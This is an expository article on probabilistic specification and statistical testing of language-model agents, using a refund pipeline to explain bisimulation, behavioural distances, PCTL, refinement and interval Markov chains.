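# Probabilistic refinement and statistical acceptance criteria for sampled agent outputs

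## What correctness means when outputs are sampled

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the actions, such as looking up an order or sending a payment, and ordinary software carries them out. The model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. This makes the program a *sampled agent*. The same request can lead to different actions on different runs, so whoever writes the agent's specification has to state how often it may go wrong. Computer scientists have had logics and proof methods for random systems since the 1980s. Applying them to agents requires working out what to observe in a run, how errors add up when the output of one model call becomes the input to the next, and how many runs it takes to show that an error rate is low enough.

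### Why equality tests fail

An ordinary software test fixes an input x and an expected output y, and asserts that f(x) = y. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for re-testing agents after a change to their prompt or model, instead asserts that P[f(x) ⊨ φ] ≥ θ, meaning that the output has property φ with probability at least θ. This assertion allows varied outputs, since many can have property φ, and it also allows occasional failures. One run cannot show whether an agent meets this standard, because agents on either side of the threshold can pass or fail a single run.

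Users cannot always turn the randomness off, and doing so does not guarantee identical outputs. Many models have a temperature setting that controls how random the draw is, and at temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token. Reasoning models do not expose this setting to users, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports an experiment in which a model received the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The outputs differed because of server traffic. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size depends on what other users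 are sending. The batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors.

A small early difference between an agent's runs can lead to a different course of action. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs on a benchmark of software repair tasks and found that runs often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens. Scores from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used. The overall success rate can look steady even when results on individual tasks change. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), a baseline agent attempted the same 100 tasks twice at temperature zero. It succeeded on 88 the first time and 91 the second, but the result changed on 15 tasks.

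Engineers can get much closer to repeatability than this. With numerical routines whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines' completions were identical, though serving was slower (42 seconds against 26 in one speed test). *ContractBench* (2026), a benchmark with a simulated clock, fixed random seeds and temperature zero, found 25 of its 33 tasks essentially deterministic, with most of the variation in eight tasks, chiefly ones sensitive to timing. Repeatability helps a great deal with debugging, but an equality test is still inadequate because customers do not send the same message twice. Rabanser and colleagues found many models still sensitive to harmless rewording of their instructions, so a perfectly repeatable agent could handle one phrasing correctly every time and fail every time on another. Success then depends on which phrasing a customer happens to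 use, so the specification still needs a probability.

### A refund pipeline

For example, a shop might handle refund requests with five model calls. The first reads the customer's message and identifies the order and the complaint. The second retrieves the refund policy that applies, and the third decides whether to approve a refund and for how much. The fourth makes the payment if the refund was approved, and the fifth writes the reply. The shop will accept a wrong outcome in at most 1% of runs, counted end to end. Wrong outcomes include money sent to the wrong account, a wrong amount, a decision that the policy does not support, and a reply that contradicts what the system did.

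The pipeline and its numbers are illustrative, but agents do make errors like these. When Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common type of violation across all models.

### Traces and labelled Markov chains

A *trace* is the sequence of observable events in one run, such as tool calls, payments and messages. A trace of the refund pipeline might be "request read, policy retrieved, €40 approved, €40 paid to the customer's account, confirmation sent". The payment event should come from the payment system's record rather than the agent's account of what it did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives a similar example, in which an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

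An agent A running on an input x gives a probability distribution over traces, which replaces the single expected output. Bhardwaj counts the prompt, the tools, the model (including its version and sampling settings), and the surrounding control code as parts of the agent, so changing any of them produces a new agent with its own distribution.

Reasoning about such distributions requires a model that generates them, and the simplest is the *labelled Markov chain*. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) defines it as a set of states, fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next, and a function L that gives each state s a label L(s) containing everything an observer can see in that state. Suppose the refund pipeline reaches the state "approved" in 80% of runs, and from there moves to "paid, right account" with probability 0.995 and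 to "paid, wrong account" with probability 0.005. The traces that contain a misdirected payment then have total probability 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.004.

A Markov model assumes that the next move depends only on the current state. A language model uses everything in its context window, so the assumption holds only if the state contains that whole context. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) describes a model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens as a Markov chain with about T^K states, though far fewer of them correspond to sensible text. For an agent, the state must also include whatever its tools can change, such as the order database. This exact chain is far too large to write down. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which uses a refund agent as its motivating example, instead groups the steps of recorded runs into a handful of states such as "plan" and "tool result". It then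 checks whether the Markov property holds for this smaller chain, which it may not, by testing whether the previous state still helps to predict the next move once the current one is known.

### The distance between two distributions

Comparing two agents, or an agent and a standard, takes a measure of how far apart their distributions lie. The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event:

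d(μ₁, μ₂) = sup over events E of |μ₁(E) − μ₂(E)|

Suppose the old version of the decision call approves 70% of requests, refuses 20% and passes 10% to a human, and a new version approves 65%, refuses 20% and passes 15% to a human. The events that differ most are "approve" and "pass to a human", each by five percentage points, so the distance is 0.05.

Bian and Abate give the distance d a concrete meaning. If a fair coin picks one of two systems and an observer sees a single trace from it, the best possible observer names the right system with probability ½ + ½d. For the two decision calls, that probability is 52.5% after seeing one decision, hardly better than guessing. The distance also limits how much any failure rate can differ between the systems. If a reference pipeline fails in 0.4% of runs and another pipeline is within a distance of 0.006 from it, the other fails in at most 1% of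 runs.

### Properties with a probability threshold

The shop's requirement concerns a whole run, and temporal logic is the standard notation for such statements. G φ ("always") says that φ holds at every point of a trace, and F φ ("eventually") that it holds at some point. Each trace either satisfies such a formula or fails it, and this is how Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, define the safety of an agent's plan. Demanding G ¬wrong_account of every possible trace would rule out any agent with the slightest chance of an error. *Probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL) adds an operator P that bounds the probability of the traces which satisfy the formula:

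P≥0.99 [ G ¬wrong_account ]

The formula means that, with probability at least 0.99, no payment goes to a wrong account. The chain above satisfies it, since 1 − 0.004 = 0.996. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies the same notation to text that a language model generates. In this notation, the shop's end-to-end target is P≤0.01 [ F wrong_outcome ].

The property must be chosen carefully, because an agent that refuses every request never pays a wrong account and so satisfies the first formula. This risk arises in practice. Dantas and colleagues describe a study on τ-bench in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correctly completed in most settings. The refund pipeline's definition of a wrong outcome therefore includes a refusal that the policy does not support.

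### Which differences count

All of these definitions require somebody to choose the labels. An *observation map* is the rule that turns everything that happened in a run into labels. In a labelled Markov chain, it is the function L. "Your refund is on its way" and "We have sent your money back" are different strings, but a sensible map gives both the label "refund confirmed". Two payments that differ in one digit of the account number should usually get different labels.

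How consistent an agent looks depends heavily on the level of detail at which its runs are compared. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks and compared the runs at three levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sequences of tool names had an average similarity of 0.87, and the arguments passed to the tools scored 0.69. The final replies matched word for word in fewer than 5% of comparisons. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures are dated, but how consistent newer models look would also depend on the level chosen.

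Yagubyan also found that variation in arguments did not predict failure, and judged it benign. That seems right for search phrases and capitalization, but the finding should not be carried over to payments. His measure gives every argument equal weight, so an agent could score well on it while sending money to the wrong account. A map for the refund pipeline should ignore most arguments but be strict about the account and the amount. It also needs information from outside the agent, since a payment event does not show whose account the money should have reached.

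Every later definition depends on the map, as a small example shows. Agent A always pays the right account and always replies with one fixed sentence. Agent B pays the right account in 99% of runs and always replies with a different sentence with the same meaning. If the map records only tool names, the distance between the agents is 0. If it also records whether the account is right, the distance is 0.01. If it records the exact text of the reply, the distance is 1, the maximum. Merging labels can never increase the distance, because every event visible under the coarser map is also visible under the finer one. A team could therefore make almost any two agents "equivalent" by observing little enough, so a tolerance of 0.01 is meaningful only when the map is also stated.

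### Failure rate, confidence level and stated certainty

Discussions of agents often use "99%" for three different quantities. The *tolerated failure rate* is part of the specification: at most 1% of refund runs may end wrongly. The agent's true failure rate is a fixed number that nobody knows exactly. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) distinguishes the true rate from the observed rate, an estimate that changes from one batch of test runs to the next.

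The *confidence level* is a property of the test and describes how rarely the test would accept an agent that violates the tolerance. Suppose the shop tolerates wrong outcomes in 1% of runs and accepts its pipeline if 100 independent test runs contain none. A pipeline that errs in 2% of runs passes with probability 0.98^100, or about 13%. One that errs in just over 1% of runs passes about 37% of the time, so the rule has a confidence level of only 63% for that tolerance. Requiring more clean runs would raise the confidence level without changing the tolerance.

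The agent's *stated certainty*, such as "I am 99% sure this refund is correct", is a separate quantity that appears in the output itself. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of prompting agents for their confidence, and under all three the stated figure consistently exceeded the observed success rate. The scores helped to rank runs by doubtfulness, but they had to be recalibrated against real outcomes before they could be read as probabilities. Having the agent review its work may not help, since *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found agents less well calibrated after a task than before it. Rabanser and colleagues report that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Even so, establishing that an agent is right 99% of the time when it says "99%" takes the same kind of outcome data as measuring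 its failure rate directly.

A failure rate also has to be defined over a particular population of requests. Milletarì and Kundu distinguish the success probability on one fixed task from the average over all the tasks an agent will meet. A low average failure rate can hide a high rate on some tasks. If 98% of refund requests are routine and go wrong 0.5% of the time, while the other 2% involve a changed bank account and go wrong 25.5% of the time, the overall failure rate is 0.98 × 0.005 + 0.02 × 0.255 = 1%. The pipeline meets its target but still fails about a quarter of the customers who have changed banks. If the test set leaves those customers out, repeating the same test requests more often won't reveal the problem.

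### Three notions of correctness

An agent can *match a reference system*, meaning its observable behaviour stays close to the reference's. ε-bisimulation is the version of this that compares the two step by step. An agent can also *refine a specification*, meaning the specification permits everything the agent may do. Or it can pass *statistical model checking*, which uses sampled runs to test, at a stated confidence level, whether a property holds with at least the required probability.

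## Matching a reference system: exact and approximate bisimulation

A shop that already trusts one refund pipeline could require its replacement to behave the same way. It could compare the two pipelines' distributions over traces. *Bisimulation* is a stricter comparison that works one step at a time. Two states match if an observer sees the same thing in both and if they have the same probability of moving next into each group of matching states.

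### Exact bisimulation

The computer scientists Larsen and Skou published the probabilistic definition in 1991, and Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, give it for labelled Markov chains. Write P(s)(C) for the probability that a chain in state s moves into the set of states C at the next step. An equivalence relation R, which divides the states into classes, is a *probabilistic bisimulation* if any two states s and t in the same class satisfy

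L(s) = L(t), and P(s)(C) = P(t)(C) for every class C.

Two states are *bisimilar* if some such relation puts them in the same class. To compare two systems, one treats their chains as separate parts of a single chain and checks whether their starting states are bisimilar.

A chain of five states shows how the check works. States s and t are both labeled "deciding", a₁ and a₂ are both labeled "approved", and r is labeled "refused". The approved states differ only in an internal note that no observer sees. From s, the chain moves to a₁ with probability 0.8 and to r with probability 0.2. From t, it moves to a₁ with probability 0.5, to a₂ with 0.3 and to r with 0.2. Once the chain reaches a₁, a₂ or r, it stays there. The check uses the classes {s, t}, {a₁, a₂} and {r}. States in the same class have the same label. Both s and t move into {a₁, a₂} with total probability 0.8 and into {r} with 0.2,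 and a₁ and a₂ both stay in their class with probability 1. So s and t are bisimilar, even though their probabilities of reaching a₁ differ.

Bisimilar states satisfy the same formulas of PCTL*, an extension of PCTL in which the operator P can bound the probability of any combination of temporal conditions. If the old pipeline satisfies P≤0.01 [ F wrong_outcome ], every pipeline bisimilar to it does too. Verification tools therefore save work by merging each class of bisimilar states into one state and checking the formula on the smaller chain, which here has three states instead of five.

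Bisimilar states also produce the same traces with the same probabilities, but the converse fails. Bian and Abate give a small example with two states s₁ and s₂, both labelled a. From s₁ the chain always moves to one further state labelled a, and then goes to b or c with probability 0.5 each. From s₂ the random choice comes a step earlier. The chain moves with equal probability to one of two states labelled a, of which one always leads to b and the other always to c. Both starting states give the traces a, a, b and a, a, c with probability 0.5 each. Yet only s₁ satisfies

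P=1 [ X P=0.5 [ X b ] ]

where X means "at the next step". The formula means that after one step, b is certain to be an even chance.

In the refund pipeline, b and c could be "approved" and "refused". One agent decides as it writes the outcome, while the other has already decided in an earlier, hidden reasoning step. Counting outcomes over complete runs cannot distinguish the two. An engineer could distinguish them by restarting runs from the middle state, because the first agent would draw again and the second would repeat its decision. Bisimulation is therefore stricter than the shop needs if its target concerns only end-to-end failures.

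Exact matching is also sensitive to tiny changes in probability. If the probability that t leads to a refusal rises from 0.2 to 0.200000001, and the probability of an approval falls by the same amount, s and t are no longer bisimilar, even though no practical number of test runs would reveal the change.

Very few equivalences remain if we keep only those that survive small errors in the probabilities. *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two states stay equivalent under all arbitrarily small changes to the existing transition probabilities, they stay equivalent under every change that adds no new transitions. Two distinct states can be equivalent in this robust sense only if they share a label and every successor of one is robustly equivalent to every successor of the other. The approved states a₁ and a₂ meet this condition,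 but the deciding states s and t do not, and neither does any pair of distinct states whose next visible step is random. For a sampled agent, the definition of equivalence therefore has to include a tolerance.

### Allowing an error of ε at each step

Josée Desharnais and colleagues proposed the best-known way to do this. A symmetric relation R is an *ε-bisimulation* if, for all related states s and t and every set of states A,

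L(s) = L(t), and P(s)(A) ≤ P(t)(R(A)) + ε.

Here R(A) is the set of all states related to some member of A. If s moves into A with some probability, t must move into R(A) with at least that probability minus ε. Because R is symmetric, the same must hold with s and t exchanged. When ε = 0, this is ordinary bisimulation.

Suppose the reference version of the refund decision approves a certain kind of request with probability 0.70, refuses it with probability 0.20 and passes it to a human with probability 0.10. The implementation's probabilities for these outcomes are 0.69, 0.20 and 0.11. If the run ends there, each outcome in one system is related to the same outcome in the other, and we still have to compare the two systems' probabilities for every set of outcomes.

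| Set of outcomes | Reference | Implementation | Smallest ε needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| refuse | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| human | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| approve or refuse | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| approve or human | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| refuse or human | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.01 |

The two decisions are therefore ε-bisimilar for ε = 0.01 but for no smaller ε. Spork and colleagues also describe the relation in terms of paired moves, which is perhaps easier to picture. The two systems can draw their outcomes jointly so that both approve with probability 0.69, both refuse with probability 0.20 and both pass the case to a human with probability 0.10. With the remaining probability of 0.01, the reference approves while the implementation passes the case to a human. The systems stay matched with probability at least 1 − ε.

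The comparison also covers what happens after the decision. Suppose the reference pays a wrong account in 0.5% of approved cases and the implementation does so in 3%. The two "approved" states then differ by 0.025, so at ε = 0.01 they are unrelated, and nothing in the implementation matches the reference's 0.70 chance of approval. The smallest ε that works for the two pipelines is 0.025, the difference at the worst step. Differences at several steps can still add up over a run, and Bian and Abate bound the distance between traces after k steps by 1 − (1 − ε)^k.

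### Chains of small differences

ε-bisimilarity is not transitive. If s is ε₁-bisimilar to t, and t is ε₂-bisimilar to u, then s and u are only guaranteed to be (ε₁ + ε₂)-bisimilar. Spork and colleagues show how large the accumulated difference can become with a chain of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, in which sᵢ leads to some outcome with probability i/n. Neighbouring states are 1/n-bisimilar, but s₀ never leads to the outcome and sₙ always does.

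This could easily happen to a team that updates its agent often. If the team accepts each version because it is within 0.01 of the previous one, a hundred updates could take the agent from never paying a certain kind of claim to always paying it. Comparing every version with one fixed reference avoids the problem.

Another definition, which several authors have used, looks simpler but can relate states that behave very differently. It requires |P(s)(A) − P(t)(A)| ≤ ε only for sets A that are *closed* under the relation, meaning that A contains every state related to any of its members. Suppose we add two states with the same label to the chain s₀, …, sₙ: v, which always moves to s₀, and w, which always moves to sₙ. Any closed set that contains s₀ must also contain s₁, and so on up to sₙ. Both v and w enter that set with probability 1, so the definition relates them for any ε of at least 1/n.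 Two steps later, however, the outcome is impossible from v and certain from w. The intermediate states that link them need never occur in any run of either system. Spork and colleagues discuss a similar example and call the definition's use as a measure of similar behaviour "questionable". Under the definition of Desharnais and colleagues, v and w are unrelated, because the set {s₀} breaks the inequality.

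One could instead require the relation to be transitive, so that related states could be merged as in the exact case. But Spork and colleagues found that the tolerances then no longer add up predictably, and that the relation can even separate two systems that are exactly bisimilar. The same happens with a variant that relates two systems if small changes to their probabilities would make them bisimilar.

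Two other variants look more useful for agents. An *up-to-(n, ε)* bisimulation limits the comparison to n steps, which suits a pipeline with a fixed number of calls. *Weak* bisimulation ignores how long a system stays in states that look the same. Without it, an agent that takes three silent reasoning steps before approving a refund fails to match one that takes only one, because their labels don't match at each step. Spork and colleagues also define an approximate version of weak bisimulation.

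### Behavioural distances and discounting

A yes-or-no relation at a given ε discards information about how far apart two systems are. A *behavioural distance* instead gives every pair of states a number between 0 and 1. The usual construction rests on the *Kantorovich distance*, which treats two probability distributions as two piles of sand and asks for the cheapest way to turn one into the other. Moving an amount m of probability from state s′ to state t′ costs m times the distance between those states. Turkenburg, Beohar and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Witnesses for Lower Bounds on Behavioural Distances*, describe the recursion for labelled Markov chains. States with different labels have distance 1. For states with the same label,

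d(s, t) = λ · min over w of Σ w(s′, t′) · d(s′, t′)

where w ranges over all ways of pairing the next moves of s with those of t, and d is the smallest function that satisfies the equation. Turkenburg and colleagues use λ = 1. The general factor λ, between 0 and 1, appears in Castiglioni, Gebler and Tini (2016), in *Logical Characterization of Bisimulation Metrics*.

In the refund pipelines that also differ after approval, with λ = 1, the two "approved" states are at distance 0.025. Matching the two decisions pairs 0.69 of probability between these states, which adds 0.69 × 0.025 = 0.01725, and moves 0.01 from "approve" to "human" at distance 1, which adds 0.01. The total is about 0.027, slightly more than the ε of 0.025, because this distance sums the differences along the run, each weighted by the probability of reaching it. Bian and Abate cite a result that this distance is an upper bound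 on the total variation distance between complete traces, so the failure rates of these two pipelines can differ by at most about 2.7 percentage points.

A value of λ below 1 *discounts* the future. With λ = 0.9, a difference that first appears at step 50 counts for 0.9^50 of its size, or about 0.5%. Suppose two agents behave identically for 49 steps, after which one always deletes the order database and the other never does. Their distance is about 0.005, so they would pass a tolerance of 0.01. Discounting makes sense in reinforcement learning, where a reward now is often worth more than the same reward later. There seems to be no similar reason to treat a wrong payment as less serious because it came at the end of a long run.

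When runs have no end, the undiscounted Kantorovich distance can be large even between systems that differ only slightly at each step. *ε-Distance via Lévy-Prokhorov Lifting* (Desharnais and Sokolova, 2025) compares a perfect channel with one that fails with probability ε each time it sends a message. The imperfect channel delivers n messages in a row with probability (1 − ε)^n, which falls towards zero as n grows. The undiscounted Kantorovich distance between the channels is therefore 1, the maximum, for any ε > 0. Their *ε-distance*, defined as the smallest δ for which two systems are δ-bisimilar, is only ε.

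Their main result puts the two approaches in the same form. They replace the Kantorovich distance between distributions in the recursive equation with the Lévy-Prokhorov distance. This is the smallest ε for which each distribution gives every set X at most ε more probability than the other gives to the states within ε of X. One number limits both how much probability may go unmatched and how far apart matched states may be. The ε-distance is the smallest solution of the new equation.

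The choice of distance for an agent specification depends on whether it should describe the quality of a single step, as the ε-distance does, or a whole run, as the undiscounted Kantorovich distance does. Fixing the maximum run length, which the refund pipeline's specification can do, avoids both the channel problem and the need for a discount.

### The cost of computing these relations

Exact bisimilarity can be decided in polynomial time once the chain is written out. Deng and Du (2018), in *Logical, Metric, and Algorithmic Characterisations of Probabilistic Bisimulation*, give an algorithm that turns each comparison of two distributions into a maximum-flow problem, which measures how much probability can flow from one to the other along pairs of related states. The algorithm builds the state space only as needed, so it can often show that two states differ without exploring the rest of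 the space.

Tolerances make the computation harder. Bian and Abate cite an algorithm that finds the largest ε-bisimulation on n states in time of order n^7. Up to a constant factor, that is ten million operations for ten states and 10^21 for a thousand. Spork and colleagues proved that the transitive variant is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time.

Showing that two systems do *not* match can take less work, because a team can reject an implementation using a lower bound on the distance instead of the exact value. Turkenburg and colleagues developed a proof system for lower bounds on the undiscounted Kantorovich distance. Each proof examines finitely many states, so it can work even when the chain is infinite.

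### Applying bisimulation to language-model agents

All of these algorithms need the transition probabilities, which are rarely available for a language-model agent. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) define the agent's state as its whole interaction history. The resulting chain is too large for exact computation, so they train a neural network on pairs of sampled runs to approximate a distance.

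Their distance compares two runs of the same agent from the same history. A language model that detects entailment and contradiction scores each pair of actions 0 if they are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relation is unclear. The distance is the expected discounted sum of these scores. Fine-tuning agents to lower this distance reduced the relative spread of their progress scores by up to 30.9% on the benchmark τ²-bench and 50.5% on ToolSandbox. Final task progress improved in all eight combinations of model and benchmark.

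This is useful evidence that consistency and competence can rise together, but the measure compares two independent runs, whereas bisimulation distance pairs runs so that they agree as often as possible. The refund decision with probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 has a bisimulation distance of 0 from an identical copy, yet two independent draws disagree 46% of the time. The measure therefore captures how spread out an agent's behaviour is. An agent that refuses every refund would score perfectly, and Abichandani and colleagues say that consistency is independent of correctness.

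*Action-Conditioned Bisimulation for GUI Agent Memory* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses bisimulation for a different purpose, to decide when two web pages should count as the same state in an agent's memory. Apart from the controls the pages offer, its rule ignores their appearance and compares what happened after the same click on each. Two tabs of one widget, for example, can look almost identical but respond differently. On ten tasks from the MiniWoB++ benchmark, the agent succeeded 78.2% of the time with this rule, 72.3% without memory, and 70.8% when pages were merged by appearance. The comparison used one model and one random seed.

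Their rule merges pages whose distance is at most 0.30, along with any pages linked by a chain of such pairs. Because closeness is not transitive, pages at opposite ends of a chain can be much further apart than 0.30. The higher success rate suggests that this did little harm overall on these tasks, although one menu task got worse for reasons that Zhang and colleagues could not explain.

Exact bisimulation is possible when both sides share the same source of randomness. *Semantic Fusion* (2026) has a theorem about agents that each see only a slice of a shared memory. Under its assumptions, an agent's run on its own slice is probabilistically bisimilar to the whole system's run as seen through that slice. This holds even if a language model samples the proposed updates, because the model's probabilities depend only on the slice and so are the same on both sides. The theorem verifies the surrounding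 memory software but not the quality of the model's proposals.

In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) wanted to replace an agent's full history with a short summary without making the agent worse. They considered matching the full-history agent's behaviour but decided against it. Matching would mean limiting the expected total variation distance between the two agents' actions, summed over all steps. They prove that this sum is an upper limit on the difference in success rates. But it also penalizes harmless changes, since many tasks have several good solutions, and it is hard to control, because one changed action leads to histories that the original agent would not have produced.

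They therefore required only that success not fall by much. The resulting summaries cut the text given to the model by up to 71% on simulated household tasks and 57% on simulated science tasks. Success changed by +1.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.8 to +5.3. This is good evidence that an agent can work from much less information, but it would not satisfy the shop, because the interval includes a loss of 1.8 points, which is more than the shop's entire failure allowance. The definition of success must also cover everything the shop cares about, since an agent that solves the task by a new route may have side effects that the success score leaves out.

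### Finding a reference

A reference distribution exists when a new system is supposed to reproduce an older one. For example, a team may want to move a *pinned* model version, a fixed release that it keeps using, to different hardware. Or it may want a *quantized* copy, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits and so costs less to run. In both cases the team can sample the original as often as it likes, and if it has access to the weights, it can also get the token probabilities.

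Even then, the reference may not define a single output. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) shows that the same weights can produce different text at different numerical precisions, even at temperature zero. Rounding the model's scores did not help, because the differences between precisions were about 26 times larger than the rounding bins. Auditors who check which model a provider is serving have to allow for this. One statistical test in *API-TAIL* (2026) accepts both 32-bit and 16-bit versions of the reference. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes such comparisons of distributions from checks that reuse the same random seed.

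Researchers already compare quantized models with their originals in a way that resembles the one-step condition of an ε-bisimulation. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) feeds text generated by the original Qwen3-8B model to a compressed copy and records each position where the copy ranks a different token highest. This isolates the effect of compression at each step. However, it covers only histories that the original produces, and a copy running on its own will leave those histories after the first token that differs.

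A small average difference over all tokens could hide a considerable difference at the few points that decide the outcome. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found the largest gaps between original and copy at tokens such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", where the reasoning may change direction. Overall accuracy can hide differences too. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) recounts a finding by Dutta and colleagues that a compressed model can match the original's accuracy while many individual answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In the refund pipeline, the wrong decisions would then go to different customers. Total variation distance seems a fair guide to the number of changed answers. In one set of comparisons in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), the rate of changed decisions was 97% to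 99% of that distance.

Comparing agents also requires an observation map. *Measuring the Task Value of Precision Upgrades in Closed-Loop Agents* (2026) looks for the first step at which a quantized agent and its original differ in the kind of action, the tools called or the normalized arguments, and ignores differences in wording alone.

A suitable reference is hard to find when there is no older system to reproduce. The shop's records may show that its staff approved 70% of past requests, refused 20% and passed 10% on. But those figures cover a mix of cases, so an agent could reproduce them exactly while approving the wrong people. For one clear request, the policy supports a single decision. The ideal reference would make that decision with probability 1, and matching it to within ε would mean deciding wrongly at most a fraction ε of the time. For the reply to the customer, many texts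 are acceptable, and no policy specifies how often each should appear. Unless the observation map gives them all the same label, any reference distribution over them is arbitrary, and an agent that always sent the clearest one would count as a poor match.

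## Refinement: when a specification permits many behaviours

*Refinement* requires only that the specification permit everything the implementation may do, so it needs no reference distribution over acceptable replies. Because the specification can permit far more than any single implementation does, the same specification can cover both an agent that always sends one fixed sentence and an agent that never repeats itself.

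The example is a rule for the refund pipeline. When the policy allows a refund, the agent may approve it or refer it to a person, and its probability of paying a wrong account must be at most 0.001.

### Open choices and random choices

The rule attaches a probability to wrong payments but not to referrals. The choice between approving and referring is *nondeterministic*, meaning that the specification leaves it open. Stoelinga's *An introduction to probabilistic automata* lists four reasons for leaving a choice open. The designer may want to give implementers freedom, or may not know the relative speeds of the components. The environment may make the choice, as when a customer decides what to write. Or the designer may know only a lower and an upper bound on a probability.

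The law of large numbers does not apply to a choice that the specification leaves open. If an agent refers each request to a person at random with probability 0.3, it will refer about 300 of every 1,000 requests. If the specification says only "approve or refer", a compliant agent could refer none of them or all of them. A shop that treated this choice as a fair coin and hired staff for 500 referrals could receive 1,000.

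A *probabilistic automaton* has both kinds of choice. Each state offers one or more transitions, and the choice between them is left open. Each transition consists of an action and a probability distribution from which the next state is drawn. A *scheduler* is a rule that picks the transition, possibly at random, based on the history of the run so far. Once we fix a scheduler, every event has a probability. Until then, each event has only a range of possible probabilities, from the lowest that any scheduler can produce to the highest.

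In this notation, the state "policy allows" has two transitions with the action "decide", one to "approved" and one to "referred". The state "approved" has two transitions with the action "pay". One always reaches the right account, and the other reaches a wrong account with probability 0.001. A scheduler may choose randomly between the two payment transitions, so the specification permits any probability of paying a wrong account from 0 to 0.001. Stoelinga uses the same technique to specify a channel that loses between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 of its messages.

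### Probabilistic simulation

Roberto Segala and Nancy Lynch developed simulation relations for these automata in the 1990s. A relation R between implementation states and specification states is a *probabilistic simulation* if the specification can match every move of the implementation. Whenever s R t and s has a transition with action a to a distribution μ, t must have a transition with action a to a distribution ν that R couples with μ. A coupling is a set of weights w(x, y) ≥ 0 such that

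Σ_y w(x, y) = μ(x), Σ_x w(x, y) = ν(y), and w(x, y) = 0 unless x R y.

The weights divide each implementation state's probability among specification states that permit it. The implementation refines the specification if R relates their starting states. In the *combined* version, t may also respond with a random mixture of its transitions. Stoelinga shows that without such mixtures, an implementation that flips a coin between two options would not match a specification that permits both.

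Suppose an agent approves a request after a quick check with probability 0.5, approves it after a detailed check with probability 0.2, and refers it with probability 0.3. After either approval, it pays a wrong account with probability 0.0004. The specification's behaviour matches the decision when its approval transition has weight 0.7 and its referral transition has weight 0.3. The coupling assigns both kinds of approval to the specification's single state "approved". The payment matches when the specification's riskier transition has weight 0.4, since 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004. The agent therefore refines the rule. An agent that paid a wrong account with probability 0.002 would not, because no mixture of 0 and 0.001 gives 0.002.

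Simulation only limits what the implementation does. An agent that receives a request and then stops forever has no moves to match, so it refines every specification. A specification in this style needs a separate requirement that runs finish.

### Ranges of probability

Engineers may find it more natural to write the permitted probabilities directly. *Parametric Verification* (2019) defines *interval Markov chains*, in which each possible transition has a range of probabilities.

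| From | To | Permitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| policy allows | approved | 0 to 1 |
| policy allows | referred | 0 to 1 |
| approved | right account | 0.999 to 1 |
| approved | wrong account | 0 to 0.001 |

All other transitions from these two states have probability 0. An ordinary Markov chain satisfies the specification if its probabilities fit these ranges. The chain's states need not match the specification's one to one, because several of the chain's moves can contribute to one permitted move, as the two kinds of approval do. The probabilities leaving each state must add up to 1, so an agent that stops before paying an approved refund does not satisfy this specification.

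*Satisfiability Bounds for ω-regular Properties in Interval-valued Markov Chains* (2018) distinguishes two possible meanings of the ranges. Each transition may have one fixed, unknown probability, or the system may choose a new probability within the range each time it visits the state. Suppose a customer sends the same request twice and both requests lead to the state "policy allows". If the agent approves with a fixed probability p, the two decisions differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. If the agent can choose a new probability for each visit, it can always approve the first request and refer the second.

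An agent specification usually needs the meaning that allows a new choice of probabilities, because the model has the earlier request in its context while the small specification has no record of it. *Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints* (2017) explains that fixing the probabilities once and for all also requires the implementation to have the same structure as the specification. That would exclude the agent with two kinds of approval.

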